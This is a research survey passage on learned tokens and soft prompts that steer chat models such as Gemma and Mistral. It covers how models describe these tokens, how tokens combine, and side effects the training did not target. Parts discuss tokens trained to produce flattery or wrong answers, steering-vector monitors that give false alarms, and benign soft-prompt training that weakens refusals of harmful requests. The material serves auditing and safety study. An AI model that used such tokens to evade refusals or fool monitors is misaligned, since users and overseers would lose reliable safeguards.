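Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues followed this up in October 2025 with a fuller study of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a chat model with 4 billion weights. They trained each word as follows:

1. Take questions from LIMA, a collection of varied requests, and add "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" is the new word.
2. For the chosen answer, have a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, answer the question under a written instruction such as "Be as concise as possible". The rejected answer is an ordinary one.
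3. Starting from a neutral word such as "accurate" or "single", train the new word's embedding until Gemma favours the chosen answers.

Gemma never receives the written instruction, so the word can get its meaning only from the answers that follow it. In later work, Africa and Holmes train a word through questions about a trait, and *Skill Neologisms* (2026) trains words on examples of a skill.

The preference loss is called APO-up. Let $\Delta_c$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, and $\Delta_r$ the same for the rejected answer. The loss is

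$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c-\Delta_r)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_c\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. On its own, the first term would allow both answers to become less probable, as long as the rejected one fell further. With $\beta=0.2$, for example, raising the chosen answer by 10 and lowering the rejected one by 10 brings the first term down from 0.69 to 0.02. Lowering them by 5 and 25 does exactly the same. The second term separates the two cases, because it is 0.13 in the first and 1.31 in the second.

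Words trained with the APO-up loss achieved 92% of the intended change on average, compared with 70% for the plain likelihood loss. Most of the difference came from four of the seven words, including one that makes Gemma use "like" as often as possible (103% with APO-up, 30% with the likelihood loss).

To keep the learned vectors from growing too long, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added a penalty in some runs:

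$$0.1\times\max(\lVert e\rVert-1,\;0)$$

An embedding of length 1 or less adds nothing to the loss, and one of length 3 adds 0.2. In image generators, a pseudo-word whose embedding is too long is barely affected by the words around it, which would be a serious fault in a word meant for many different sentences.

### How well the words control Gemma

To compare concepts with different units, the group calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers each word closed:

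$$\text{share of gap}=\frac{\text{score with the word}-\text{normal score}}{\text{training-answer score}-\text{normal score}}$$

A judge model scored Gemma's normal answers 1.6 out of 10 for flattery, the training answers 8.5, and the answers with the new word 8.7. The share is therefore $7.1/6.9$, or 103%, which means that the word overshot its training data. The word for short answers also overshot, with answers averaging 54 words, compared with 90 in the training data.

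Six of the seven words closed between 95% and 105% of the gap. The word for long answers closed only 36%, raising the average length from 778 words to 1,046, compared with 1,512 in the training answers. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had already noted that even leading models have difficulty producing answers much longer or shorter than usual.

These figures are for the sentence used in training. The group also tested five of the words in other sentences, such as "Answer in a ~concept manner", and in negated ones, such as "Give me a not ~concept answer". They compared the original words with versions trained on ten phrasings and six negations. For the negations, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

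| Test sentence | Trained on one phrasing | Trained on many | Trained on many, with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| Other phrasings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| Negated phrasings | 76% | 89% | 91% |

A word trained on one sentence lost about a quarter of its effect when the wording changed, and varied training fixed this. The varied versions generally also trained for ten times as many steps, which may explain part of the improvement. The negated scores are harder to interpret because the group calculated them as 100% minus the share of the gap, so a word with no effect in a negated sentence would get a perfect score.

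The group also trained words for five more specific concepts from AxBench, a standard test of methods for steering models. Gemma wrote the training answers itself, with the concept described in its instructions. A judge scored the answers Gemma gave with the new words, using a scale from 0 to 2, on whether they contained the concept, were fluent and did what the user asked.

| Concept | Concept present | Fluency | Follows the request | Overall | Overall with the concept described in words |
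|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands and places | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.92 |
| Forms of the word "write" | 1.87 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Payments and salaries | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.72 |
| Streams and streaming | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.89 |
| Images and their data types | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.83 | 1.82 | 1.81 |

The new words almost always bring their concepts into the answer without harming fluency. Four of them do about as well as a written description. The payments word does worse, because answers that mention money don't always do what the user asked.

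The AxBench words are scored on only two untargeted behaviours, fluency and following the request. Each of the seven simpler words is scored only on the behaviour it was meant to change. A short answer that left out the key fact would therefore count as a success for the short-answer word, and a false but flattering answer would count as a success for the flattery word. Neither set of tests covers factual accuracy in general or the handling of dangerous requests.

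The group also tried using the prompt to define five of the words, by showing the model ten questions, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. This closed 46% of the gap in Gemma, compared with 101% for the learned words. But it closed 96% in Gemini-2.5-Flash and 86% in Gemini-2.5-Pro, which are much more capable models. For such models, ten examples may control a simple behaviour nearly as well as a learned vector, which people can't read.

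### Asking the model what a word means

The frozen model uses the new word correctly, so Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked it to define the word, which they call self-verbalisation. In the simplest version, they asked for synonyms. For fuller descriptions, they used a twelve-item questionnaire that asked for synonyms, a description of "~concept" responses, the sentiment of the coming answer, and an instruction that would cause the behaviour, each phrased in three ways. They wrote the first few words of each reply for the model to continue, because without them a model often treats the new word as a typing error.

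They gave the questionnaire to Gemma with and without the new word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash turn the results into one instruction. They then used the plug-in test to measure how much of the gap this instruction and each synonym closed. The "best synonym" column shows the synonym that did best on this same test, so it overstates how well the method works.

| Word trained for | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
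|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Saying "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions are far better than those researchers have obtained for soft prompts, though the behaviours they describe are also much simpler. Most of the descriptions are plainly right. The one for short answers is an instruction to give "exceptionally concise and direct" responses, and the one for flattery begins with a compliment to the user.

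However, these descriptions drew on more than Gemma's self-knowledge. Each item in the questionnaire ended with a request for a "~concept" answer, so Gemma's replies showed the behaviour as well as describing it. When asked about the flattery word, Gemma told the user how brilliant the question was. Gemini could have recognised flattery from that reply without relying on Gemma's description of itself. The group suspects that this happened with the word for saying "like". Such a description can still be correct, but it can cover only behaviour that appears in answers to the questionnaire. For example, the questionnaire wouldn't reveal that a token made the model miss bugs in code.

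The description of the "like" word correctly tells the model to use fillers such as "like" and "you know?", but it mixes this with instructions to be solitary, introspective and slightly awkward and to focus on individual elements. An auditor could not have told from the text which of these instructions mattered. "Like" made up 9.3% of the words in Gemma's answers with the new word, but only 3.1% with the description.

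"Solitary" probably came from the start of training. Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", and "single" was one of the neutral words the group used as starting points. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports the same problem in an image-and-text model, which usually described a learned token as the blank space it had started from. The starting word can therefore mislead an auditor who asks for a definition or looks up the nearest words.

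### The word for wrong answers

One of the least accurate descriptions has the highest plug-in score in the table. Gemini wrote the training answers under an instruction to be "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect". According to the description of the resulting word, the model should reply with a single random word or a random string of characters. It may also refuse to engage, cut its answers short or include misspellings and grammatical errors, but the description doesn't mention false statements.

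The description still closed 127% of the gap, compared with 103% for the word itself. The judge scored how wrong each answer was, and a random string of characters is about as wrong as an answer can be. The description scored so well because it caused more extreme behaviour than it was meant to describe.

The extra details may be real side effects of the word, some truncation and misspelling that the main score missed. Or Gemma may have improvised them because it found no better way to describe its behaviour. Its replies to the questionnaire give some support to both explanations. One was partly a long string of random characters, but others contained complete sentences, including an excited announcement that the best way to measure the water in a glass is a really big spoon. Counting the misspellings and unfinished sentences in ordinary answers, with the word and with the description, would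 show which explanation is right.

The difference would matter to anyone relying on the description. They would expect gibberish, which users notice at once, and would not think to look for confident false statements.

### "Lack" as a word for brevity

People would consider some of Gemma's synonyms unrelated, but these words cause similar behaviour in the model. The group calls them machine-only synonyms. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap to flattery, and asking for a "nonfunctional" one closed 44% of the gap to refusals.

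The idea began with an early word for single-sentence answers. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the project by its researchers, they asked Gemma for synonyms and took one of them, "lack", for a failure. Then they tried it. Asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma listed the method as "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Over many questions, the average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed

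$$\frac{42.9-15.8}{42.9-1.2}=\frac{27.1}{41.7}\approx 65\%$$

of the gap. The learned word closed 98%, with an average of 1.9 sentences.

Gemma's explanation for "lack" was invented. Its output defined the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed ten matching synonyms, including "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". A self-verbalisation can therefore contain a useful word even when its explanation is false, and only the plug-in test shows that the word is useful.

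The word "lack" shortened answers from GPT-5 as well as Gemma, cutting GPT-5's from 29 sentences to 5.5, according to a summary of the 2026 conference version of Hewitt and colleagues' paper. GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic", so it may have taken "lack" for a misspelling or short form of that word. If so, the synonym is less alien than it looks, since a person given the same odd request might make the same guess.

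The researchers consider "lack" a better description of the new word than "single-sentence", because Gemma doesn't adopt the same terse tone when asked for a single sentence. The tiramisu reply has 11 words, including its opening words, but about six sentences, since each ingredient ends in a full stop. It is a near-perfect short answer by word count but well off the target by sentence count, the measure the group used.

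Matching scores therefore don't show that two words mean the same thing to a model. The plug-in test compares the average of a single score $s$ over the replies $y$ that two prompts $a$ and $b$ produce. But

$$\mathbb{E}[s(y)\mid a]=\mathbb{E}[s(y)\mid b]\quad\text{does not imply}\quad p(y\mid x,a)=p(y\mid x,b).$$

A refusal, a one-line summary and a 200-word sentence all count as one sentence. A stricter test would compare the probabilities of whole replies, as Melamed and colleagues did for garbled prompts.

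The test also needs a comparison with unrelated words in the same request. Gemma gave its normal answers without being told "Give me a ___ answer", and adding that request may shorten an answer whatever the word is. "Corresponding", one of the synonyms for the short-answer word, has nothing to do with brevity but closed 31% of the gap. "Accurate", which may have been that word's starting point, closed 27% without any training. "Record" had no effect on the number of sentences, so not every word does this. But "statement" closed 86% of the same gap and "declaration" only 51%, although the two are close in meaning. Until someone measures the effect of a few hundred ordinary words in this position, it will be hard to say how surprising "unrivaled" or "lack" is.

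### A comparison with fine-tuning and plain instructions

Park and colleagues repeated the method in December 2025 on Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. They trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers a young schoolchild could follow. They compared each word with LoRA fine-tuning on the same answers, and also gave the unchanged model the written instruction that had produced those answers.

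| Method | Average length | Share of gap | Suitability for children (of 10) | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 303 words | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Written instruction | 55 words | 95% | 6.9 | 86% |
| New word | 53 words | 96% | 6.1 | 69% |
| LoRA | 346 words | −17% | 5.7 | 60% |
| Training answers | 41 words | 100% | 7.5 | 100% |

The new words beat LoRA on both measures, but Park and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. They did not look for settings that suit LoRA, and the fine-tuned model often repeated the same sentences until it reached the output limit. These repetitive answers account for its poor average length. Its median answer had 76 words, which closes 87% of the gap. The word for children also trained for ten passes through the data, while the LoRA model it was compared with trained for five. Each pass took less time for the word (54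 minutes against 89), but its total training time was longer.

For short answers, the new word did no better than a plain written instruction, and for children's answers it did clearly worse. When a sentence can already describe the behaviour, a learned word is harder to read and may have no advantage. The case for new words is strongest for concepts that are hard to describe, which these tests don't include.

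Park and colleagues did check one untargeted effect, whether the short-answer word made answers less accurate. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and relevance, and the median was 9 for every method. On average, the unchanged model scored highest, and each new word scored slightly higher than the written instruction and LoRA. Most of the differences were not significant. This is some evidence that the words do little harm, but a general score would not reveal a loss confined to one type of question.

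They also asked Mistral to explain the words. For the children's word, it gave synonyms including "childlike", "innocent" and "simple". For the short-answer word, it gave "momentary", "fleeting" and "transient", which describe short periods of time rather than short texts. When they added to the question that the user wanted to understand it as a language model, Mistral gave "brief", "concise" and "terse" instead. Twice it compared the word's meaning to "average", probably because the vector had started as a copy of "general".

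When Mistral was asked for an instruction that would cause its short answers, it twice recommended taking a deep breath and focusing on the present moment. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the questionnaire, but left this out and wrote a sensible instruction to be brief and direct. The summary is more useful than the raw replies, but it depends on what the summariser judges plausible, so a strange but true side effect might also be discarded.

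While describing the children's word, Mistral also invented two words, "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and defined the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suggest that these were attempts to write the new word itself, which never appeared in an answer during training. They also suggest that the "poor" in "Poornessily" may mean unadorned. They left further study of the invented words to future work, so it isn't known whether asking for "a poornessily answer" would produce a simpler one.

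### Using a new word to examine an "evil" vector

Researchers can also use a new word to investigate another control, the steering vector. This is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's internal activity while it writes, to push its answers towards some trait. To make a vector for "evil", researchers took the average activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, while it gave evil answers and subtracted the average for normal ones. A judge gave the steered answers 93 out of 100 for evil.

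When they asked the steered model to describe itself, its replies were somewhat incoherent, so they trained a new word on the steered answers and asked the normal model what the word meant. A summary of the normal model's replies described something closer to masochistic existential dread than to evil. The normal model did describe a second word as evil, after that word was trained on answers from a model that had simply been told to be evil. Yet the "dread" word produced answers that scored 80 for evil.

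The researchers then tested the description without using the new word. They instructed the model to be "dreadful but not evil" and measured how far its internal activity lay along the supposed evil vector. The activity lay about as far along the vector as it did for the steered answers, although the judge gave the new answers only 19 for evil. A developer who used this vector to detect evil answers would get false alarms from text that was merely gloomy.

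Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, showed a similar pattern. The model described the new word for it mainly as warmth, and gave synonyms including "smitten" and "head-over-heels". Answers written to be warm but not sycophantic still lay far along the vector, but their sycophancy score fell from 89 to 55. The model described the word for the third trait, making things up, as "mysticism". Mystical answers also lay far along that word's vector, but their score for the trait did not fall much. They tended to correct a false premise and then play along with it, which the judge counted as making things up.

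This is a better use of self-verbalisation than the plug-in scores alone, because the description led to a prediction about a different measurement, and the prediction could have failed. But the vector seems to respond to evil as well as dread, since answers written to be "evil but not dreadful" lay almost as far along it as the dreadful ones.

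## Using several learned tokens in one prompt

A user who has one learned token for short answers and another for flattering ones may want to use both in one prompt. Combining them also tests specificity, because if each token changes only its own behaviour, the answer should be as short as the first alone makes it and as flattering as the second alone makes it.

A failed test doesn't prove that a token has side effects, because the two behaviours may conflict, the model may be bad at meeting two requests at once, or two unfamiliar vectors in one sentence may disrupt its processing. A written request for the same two behaviours is a useful comparison, because a conflict or a weak model would affect that request too.

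### Pairs of words trained separately

Park and colleagues trained their two words for Mistral separately and then put both in one request. The average answer grew from 53 words with the short-answer word alone to 82 words with both, so the share of the gap closed fell from 95.5% to 84.5%. The children's word lost much more of its effect. Suitability for children fell from 6.1 out of 10 to 4.1, so the share of the gap closed fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. The combined request also had the lowest average score for accuracy and relevance of all the methods.

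These behaviours don't obviously conflict, since a child can follow a short answer. Training may have tied the short-answer word to adult vocabulary as well as brevity, because its training answers were not written for children. One mentions "neural stem cells" and "glial cells". If the word makes such technical terms more likely, it counteracts the children's word. Scoring the short-answer word's outputs for suitability for children would test this, as would asking Mistral in plain English for a short answer that a child could follow. The words clearly interfere with each other, but Park and colleagues report neither test, so the cause is unknown.

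Hewitt and colleagues tested five of their words for Gemma in pairs, using requests such as "Give me a ~concept1 and ~concept2 answer". Words trained on a single sentence closed 52% of the gap in pairs, compared with 75% when used alone in varied phrasings. Words trained on many phrasings closed 76% in pairs and 96% alone. Some of those phrasings, such as "both natural and ~concept", paired the new word with an ordinary one, so the training already included combined descriptions.

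Penalizing long vectors had helped with single words, but it lowered the score for pairs from 76% to 54%. So the interference here doesn't seem to come from excess length, which helps pseudo-words crowd out the rest of an image prompt. Some of it may come from conflicting requests, because an answer that refuses the question can't easily also answer it wrongly.

### Three words with related meanings

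In another experiment, the same group trained three words for Gemma together. "Short" is meant to produce a short answer, "numerical" an answer with more numbers, and "likely" an answer with a higher probability under Gemini than a reference answer. The probability is averaged over the length of the text, so an answer doesn't score higher just because it has fewer words.

To make the training data, the group had Gemini edit answers to be short or numerical, and sampled many answers from Gemini to find likely ones. An answer that met several criteria also became an example for requests that combine the matching learned words. The group compared the learned words with few-shot prompting, which puts five examples of the desired kind of answer in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that met each criterion, with the few-shot figure in brackets.

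| Requested | Short | Numerical | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 73.6 (92.2) | 33.3 (54.3) | 72.2 (52.3) |
| Numerical | 4.7 (11.6) | 96.9 (97.7) | 10.2 (20.3) |
| Likely | 62.8 (47.3) | 28.7 (26.4) | 66.7 (28.1) |
| Short and numerical | 39.5 (41.9) | 89.1 (89.1) | 55.1 (21.7) |
| Short and likely | 65.9 (82.9) | 14.7 (33.3) | 74.0 (60.5) |
| Numerical and likely | 3.9 (6.2) | 76.7 (96.1) | 24.4 (10.9) |
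| All three | 38.8 (40.3) | 46.5 (86.8) | 67.2 (24.2) |

Used alone, the words "short" and "likely" have such similar effects that an auditor could not tell from these results alone which word was which. The word "likely" makes 62.8% of answers short, and "short" produces likely answers slightly more often than "likely" itself does.

This could be spillover, meaning that training trained "likely" to shorten answers because many of its training answers were short. It could also be a real correlation, since the answers that Gemini finds probable may tend to be short anyway. Some evidence supports a correlation. Few-shot prompts with short examples, which use no learned token, also produced likely answers 52.3% of the time. The two properties often occurred together in the training data too, although the published counts are inconsistent. They list 289 examples as both short and likely but only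 264 as short, even though the caption says the short count includes the examples that are both.

Base rates for the untouched model would help to separate the two explanations, but the comparison leaves that model out. Its rate for "likely" would be zero by construction, because the reference is Gemma's own ordinary answer, which can't be more probable than itself. A more useful base rate would come from sampling many ordinary answers from Gemma, keeping those that count as likely, and measuring

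$$P(\text{short}\mid\text{likely})$$

If this share were as high as it is among the likely answers that the learned word produces, correlation alone could explain the short answers. If it were much lower, the word would be shortening answers beyond what correlation explains.

However, the word "likely" does more than shorten answers. Adding it to "numerical" raised the rate of likely answers from 10.2% to 24.4%, while the rate of short answers fell slightly, from 4.7% to 3.9%. The rate of numerical answers also fell, from 96.9% to 76.7%.

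With all three words, the numerical rate dropped to 46.5%. Most of this drop comes from "likely", since "short" and "numerical" together still gave 89.1%. Few-shot prompting kept the numerical rate at 86.8% for the same request, but only 24.2% of its answers were likely. Neither method achieved both goals, which suggests that they conflict. An auditor would still want to know that, with the learned words, the model handles this conflict by dropping the numbers.

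Hewitt and colleagues score each combination by the harmonic mean of its success rates, a kind of average that a single low rate pulls down. For all three concepts, the learned words score 0.48 and few-shot prompting 0.39. This doesn't tell us how many answers met all three criteria at once. If the separate rates are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the share that met all three can lie anywhere in the range

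$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2+p_3-2)\;\le\; p_{\text{all}}\;\le\;\min(p_1,p_2,p_3).$$

That means between 0% and 38.8% for the learned words, and between 0% and 24.2% for few-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting is also a weak baseline here, because Gemma is poor at learning a concept from examples in its prompt.

### A learned token for "and"

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) trains a token for each behaviour separately, then trains one more token solely to join them. It counts a combination as a success only if the answer meets every request. *Tailor* (2022) had already used a trained connector to join soft prompts for different attributes of a text, and also tried joining them without further training.

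The training has two stages, and the model stays frozen in both:

1. **Behaviour tokens.** The model receives a question with a written instruction, such as "Answer in French", and the researchers record its probabilities for each token of an answer. The same model then receives the question followed by the new token instead of the instruction. The optimiser adjusts the token until the two sets of probabilities match. This is called self-distillation, because the model supplies its own training target.
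2. **The "and" token.** The behaviour tokens are now frozen as well. The target comes from a question with two written instructions, $I_i$ and $I_j$, and the optimiser adjusts only the "and" token, which sits between the behaviour tokens $b_i$ and $b_j$.

The loss for the "and" token $a$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,I_i,I_j)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid x,b_i,a,b_j)\big)+0.5\sum_{b}\cos^2(e_a,e_b)$$

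where the sum covers all the behaviour tokens used at this stage. The second term is an orthogonality penalty. It is zero when the "and" vector is at right angles to every behaviour token, and it discourages "and" from turning into, for example, a second token for French.

Self-distillation should help keep a token's effect specific. If the French token also made answers curt, the model's probabilities would differ from those under the written instruction, and the loss would rise. The token can still have any side effect that the instruction itself has, and the loss measures the match only on the training questions.

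The group chose 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering language, length range, letter case and number of sentences. They left out four when training "and": German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. Each of the four still has its own trained token, so a combination counts as "unseen" if it includes a behaviour that "and" was never trained to join to another. The training used only pairs, so it included no combinations of three.

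### Accuracy and the order of the tokens

The table gives the percentage of answers that met every request, using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The researchers tried every order of the tokens or instructions and averaged the results. The "order gap", which they call order variance, is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst order, averaged over combinations.

| Method | Two seen | Two, unseen | Three seen | Three, unseen | Order gap, three |
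|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | n/a |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 | n/a |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 | 55.8 |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 | 40.7 |
| Tokens joined by the learned "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 25.5 |
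| Learned "and" plus written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 | 15.2 |

Learned tokens interfere with each other when placed side by side. Used alone, the tokens for seen behaviours succeed 94.7% of the time. If they worked independently, two together would succeed about $0.947^2\approx 90\%$ of the time and three about $0.947^3\approx 85\%$. Placed side by side, they succeed only 81.3% and 59.6% of the time, but with the learned "and" they reach 90.9% and 83.1%, close to the estimates for independent tokens. These estimates are rough because they ignore differences between behaviours.

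The "and" token achieves this without changing the behaviour tokens, so much of the side-by-side failure can't come from a fixed flaw in those tokens, such as a French token that always spoils the word count. The model seems to have had trouble using the tokens together when nothing joined them. If two tokens fail in combination, an auditor can't conclude from that alone that either has a side effect.

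Part of the drop on unseen combinations comes from the behaviours themselves. Written instructions have no "and" token to train, yet their score also drops from 90.7% to 71.8% on the same pairs.

The activation-steering result is weak evidence about steering vectors in general. The researchers chose each vector's strength using single behaviours, so adding two or three vectors at once may steer the model too strongly, and the answers scored only 1.1 out of 5 for quality. To merge the LoRA adapters, they randomly dropped part of each adapter's changes and averaged the rest. This kept quality high, at 4.6 to 4.7, but worked poorly on unseen combinations.

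Answers prompted with the learned "and" token scored 4.9 for quality, the same as answers prompted with written instructions. A judge model scored correctness and coherence, and only for answers that met every request, so the score could miss a narrow side effect.

Whether learned tokens work better than written instructions depends on the model. On unseen combinations of three behaviours, the tokens beat instructions by about five points in the Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights, but did slightly worse in Llama 8B, OLMo and Gemma. The order gap for three behaviours was larger with tokens than with instructions in all seven models compared. Using both was more accurate than using instructions alone in every model.

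The order of the tokens mattered much more with four behaviours. The group added a token that makes Qwen3-14B write its answer in JSON, a structured data format. Accuracy with four tokens was 53.5%, compared with 64.4% for written instructions. The order gap was 60 points, compared with 19.5 for written instructions, so the same four tokens can work well in one order and badly in another.

This means that full testing would require many prompts. Fifteen tokens can form $15\times14=210$ ordered pairs, 2,730 ordered triples and 32,760 ordered sets of four. Some of these combinations make no sense, such as a request for both French and German, but an auditor could still test only a small fraction of the rest.

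Learned tokens may also combine better with written instructions than a long text does. Sastre and Rosá found that the model was better at following a separate instruction to ask a follow-up question when the instructions included their token for "recasting" than when the prompt included the full definitions.

### What the "and" token learned

The researchers trained six versions of the "and" token for Qwen3-4B, from three starting vectors, each with and without the orthogonality penalty. The table gives accuracy on pairs.

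| Starting vector | Seen pairs, without → with penalty | Unseen pairs, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 94.5% → 93.7% | 66.9% → 69.1% |
| The ordinary word "and" | 94.2% → 94.2% | 55.2% → 70.8% |
| Average of the behaviour tokens | 94.3% → 93.5% | 58.4% → 64.4% |

All six versions score within one point of each other on seen pairs, but they range from 55.2% to 70.8% on unseen pairs. A developer who tested only on seen pairs would have no reason to prefer one version over another. D'Amour and colleagues found this underspecification in networks with trained weights, and here it occurs in a single learned vector.

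The penalty helped a great deal when the token started from the ordinary word "and". Its benefit is less certain when the token started from zero, as in the main experiments. Accuracy on unseen pairs was then 67.6% without the penalty, and 65.0%, 69.1% and 63.9% with penalty weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. There is no clear trend, so the 1.5-point gain at the chosen weight of 0.5 could be chance.

The words nearest to the behaviour tokens describe their behaviours well. The token for French is closest to "French", with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52, and the length tokens are close to numbers such as "50" and "70". But each token started as the average embedding of its written instruction, so these similarities may be left over from the start of training, as they were in Zhang and colleagues' soft prompts.

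The words nearest to the "and" token have a similarity to it of only 0.09 to 0.10, which Radevski and colleagues regard as almost random. This fits its training, since it started from zero and the penalty kept it away from the behaviour tokens. They take its isolation as evidence that it learned a general function of combining. The results on new combinations support this, but the isolation doesn't, because a vector can be far from every word for many reasons. The token might also have learned a general push to obey format constraints. Putting it after a single behaviour token, where there is nothing to join, would help distinguish these explanations.

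### Practice in combination

*Skill Neologisms* tests how much training on combinations matters, using tasks with exact answers. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model to apply operations to strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each, alone or in sequence. They then froze the model and trained new words, each 20 vectors long, for two more operations. "Shift" moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. "Inverse parity" turns odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1, so 472 becomes 101.

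They varied how many operations the training examples contained, then tested each new word together with one operation that it had not met in training:

| Operations in each training example | Inverse parity | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 46% |
| Up to two | 60% | 72% |
| Up to three | 85% | 72% |

Some combinations failed in odd ways that the averages don't show. When trained by itself, the inverse-parity word never gave the right answer with "add one" or "subtract one". The shift word was right only 46% of the time when paired with an operation that leaves the digits unchanged, even though the correct answer is the same as for "shift" alone. The tests used both orders equally, so the shift word may have worked in one order and failed in the other.

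With five or more vectors per word, accuracy was almost perfect on the kinds of combination used in training. On combinations with a new operation, accuracy rose with length at first but fell once a word had more than 20 vectors. The researchers suggest that a shorter word has less room to memorise its training combinations, so it has to learn the operation itself.

Words trained separately could also work together. With both "shift" and "inverse parity" in the prompt, the model gave the right answer more often than it did with up to 200 worked examples. The researchers repeated this in ordinary language by training a 3-billion-weight Llama model on two forms of argument, modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; hence Q") and the statistical syllogism, which reasons from what is usually true to a single case. With both words in the prompt, the model usually wrote a short text containing both arguments,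 although no training example had asked for the two together. The prompts also defined each argument and gave an example, so the learned words were not the model's only guidance.

Zhang and colleagues train each soft prompt separately but prepare it to be combined with others. In half of the training examples, they put 128 to 256 tokens of text from other questions in front of the soft prompt. It learns to work when something else comes before it, and they report that this makes combinations more reliable.

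Combining tokens can also expose faults that tests of single tokens miss. *Skill Neologisms* corrupted some of the training examples for an "inverse parity" token by replacing the operation with another one. The token still worked well alone with up to about 40% of the examples corrupted, but with 20% corrupted it already made more mistakes when combined with other operations.

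## Effects on behaviour that the training did not target

A learned token can also change how a model handles requests unrelated to the token's task, such as dangerous ones it should refuse. Few studies have looked for such effects. Park and colleagues checked the accuracy of the model's short answers, and Ramati and colleagues found soft prompts that relied on shortcuts in a dataset, but both groups tested the model on the kind of request used in training.

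### Refusals after training on harmless conversations

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest direct test in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They trained soft prompts for four frozen chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2.5). They trained each soft prompt on about 20,800 ordinary conversations, using either prompt tuning, which trains the prompt's vectors directly, or P-Tuning, in which a small extra network produces them.

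They then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as fraud and malware, and a separate guard model labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. To test for social bias, they used 15,876 multiple-choice questions. In one, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class, and the question is who is bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text adds a detail that settles it. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

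| Added to the model | Safe replies | Bias questions right, too little information | Bias questions right, enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (actual score) | 81.3% | 61.5% | 85.0% |
| LoRA | +4.9 | −5.9 | +0.2 |
| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | −6.3 | −9.4 | −12.5 |
| Prompt tuning, 50 vectors | −8.2 | −26.7 | −13.5 |
| Prompt tuning, 100 vectors | −13.2 | −32.8 | −24.3 |
| P-Tuning, 20 vectors | −15.3 | −21.6 | −9.6 |
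| P-Tuning, 50 vectors | +2.3 | −24.0 | −19.3 |
| P-Tuning, 100 vectors | +2.6 | −22.3 | −18.1 |

Across the main study, which varied the data and training settings, both kinds of soft prompt made the models significantly less safe. Llama 3 changed little, while Mistral, whose makers describe no safety training, became less safe by the largest amount. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) and *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) report that training the weights on harmless data can also weaken refusals, but LoRA had the opposite effect in the main study.

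It is doubtful that longer prompts do more harm, despite the pattern in the table, because the averages for 20 vectors exclude runs in which the model had become very poor at conversation. In a separate check that covered every run, the guard model rated 28.8% of the replies with 20 directly trained vectors unsafe, compared with 18.7% for the untouched models. This loss of 10 points is larger than the loss with 50 vectors. GPT-4.1 rated 28.5% of the same replies unsafe, so the loss doesn't depend on one judge.

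### More wrong answers but a lower bias score

The bias results are easy to misread. When a question gives too little information, every answer other than "unknown" is an error, and the bias score is

$$\text{bias}=(\text{error rate})\times(2s-1),$$

where $s$ is the share of those errors that fit the stereotype. A model whose errors fit the stereotype half the time scores zero, however many errors it makes.

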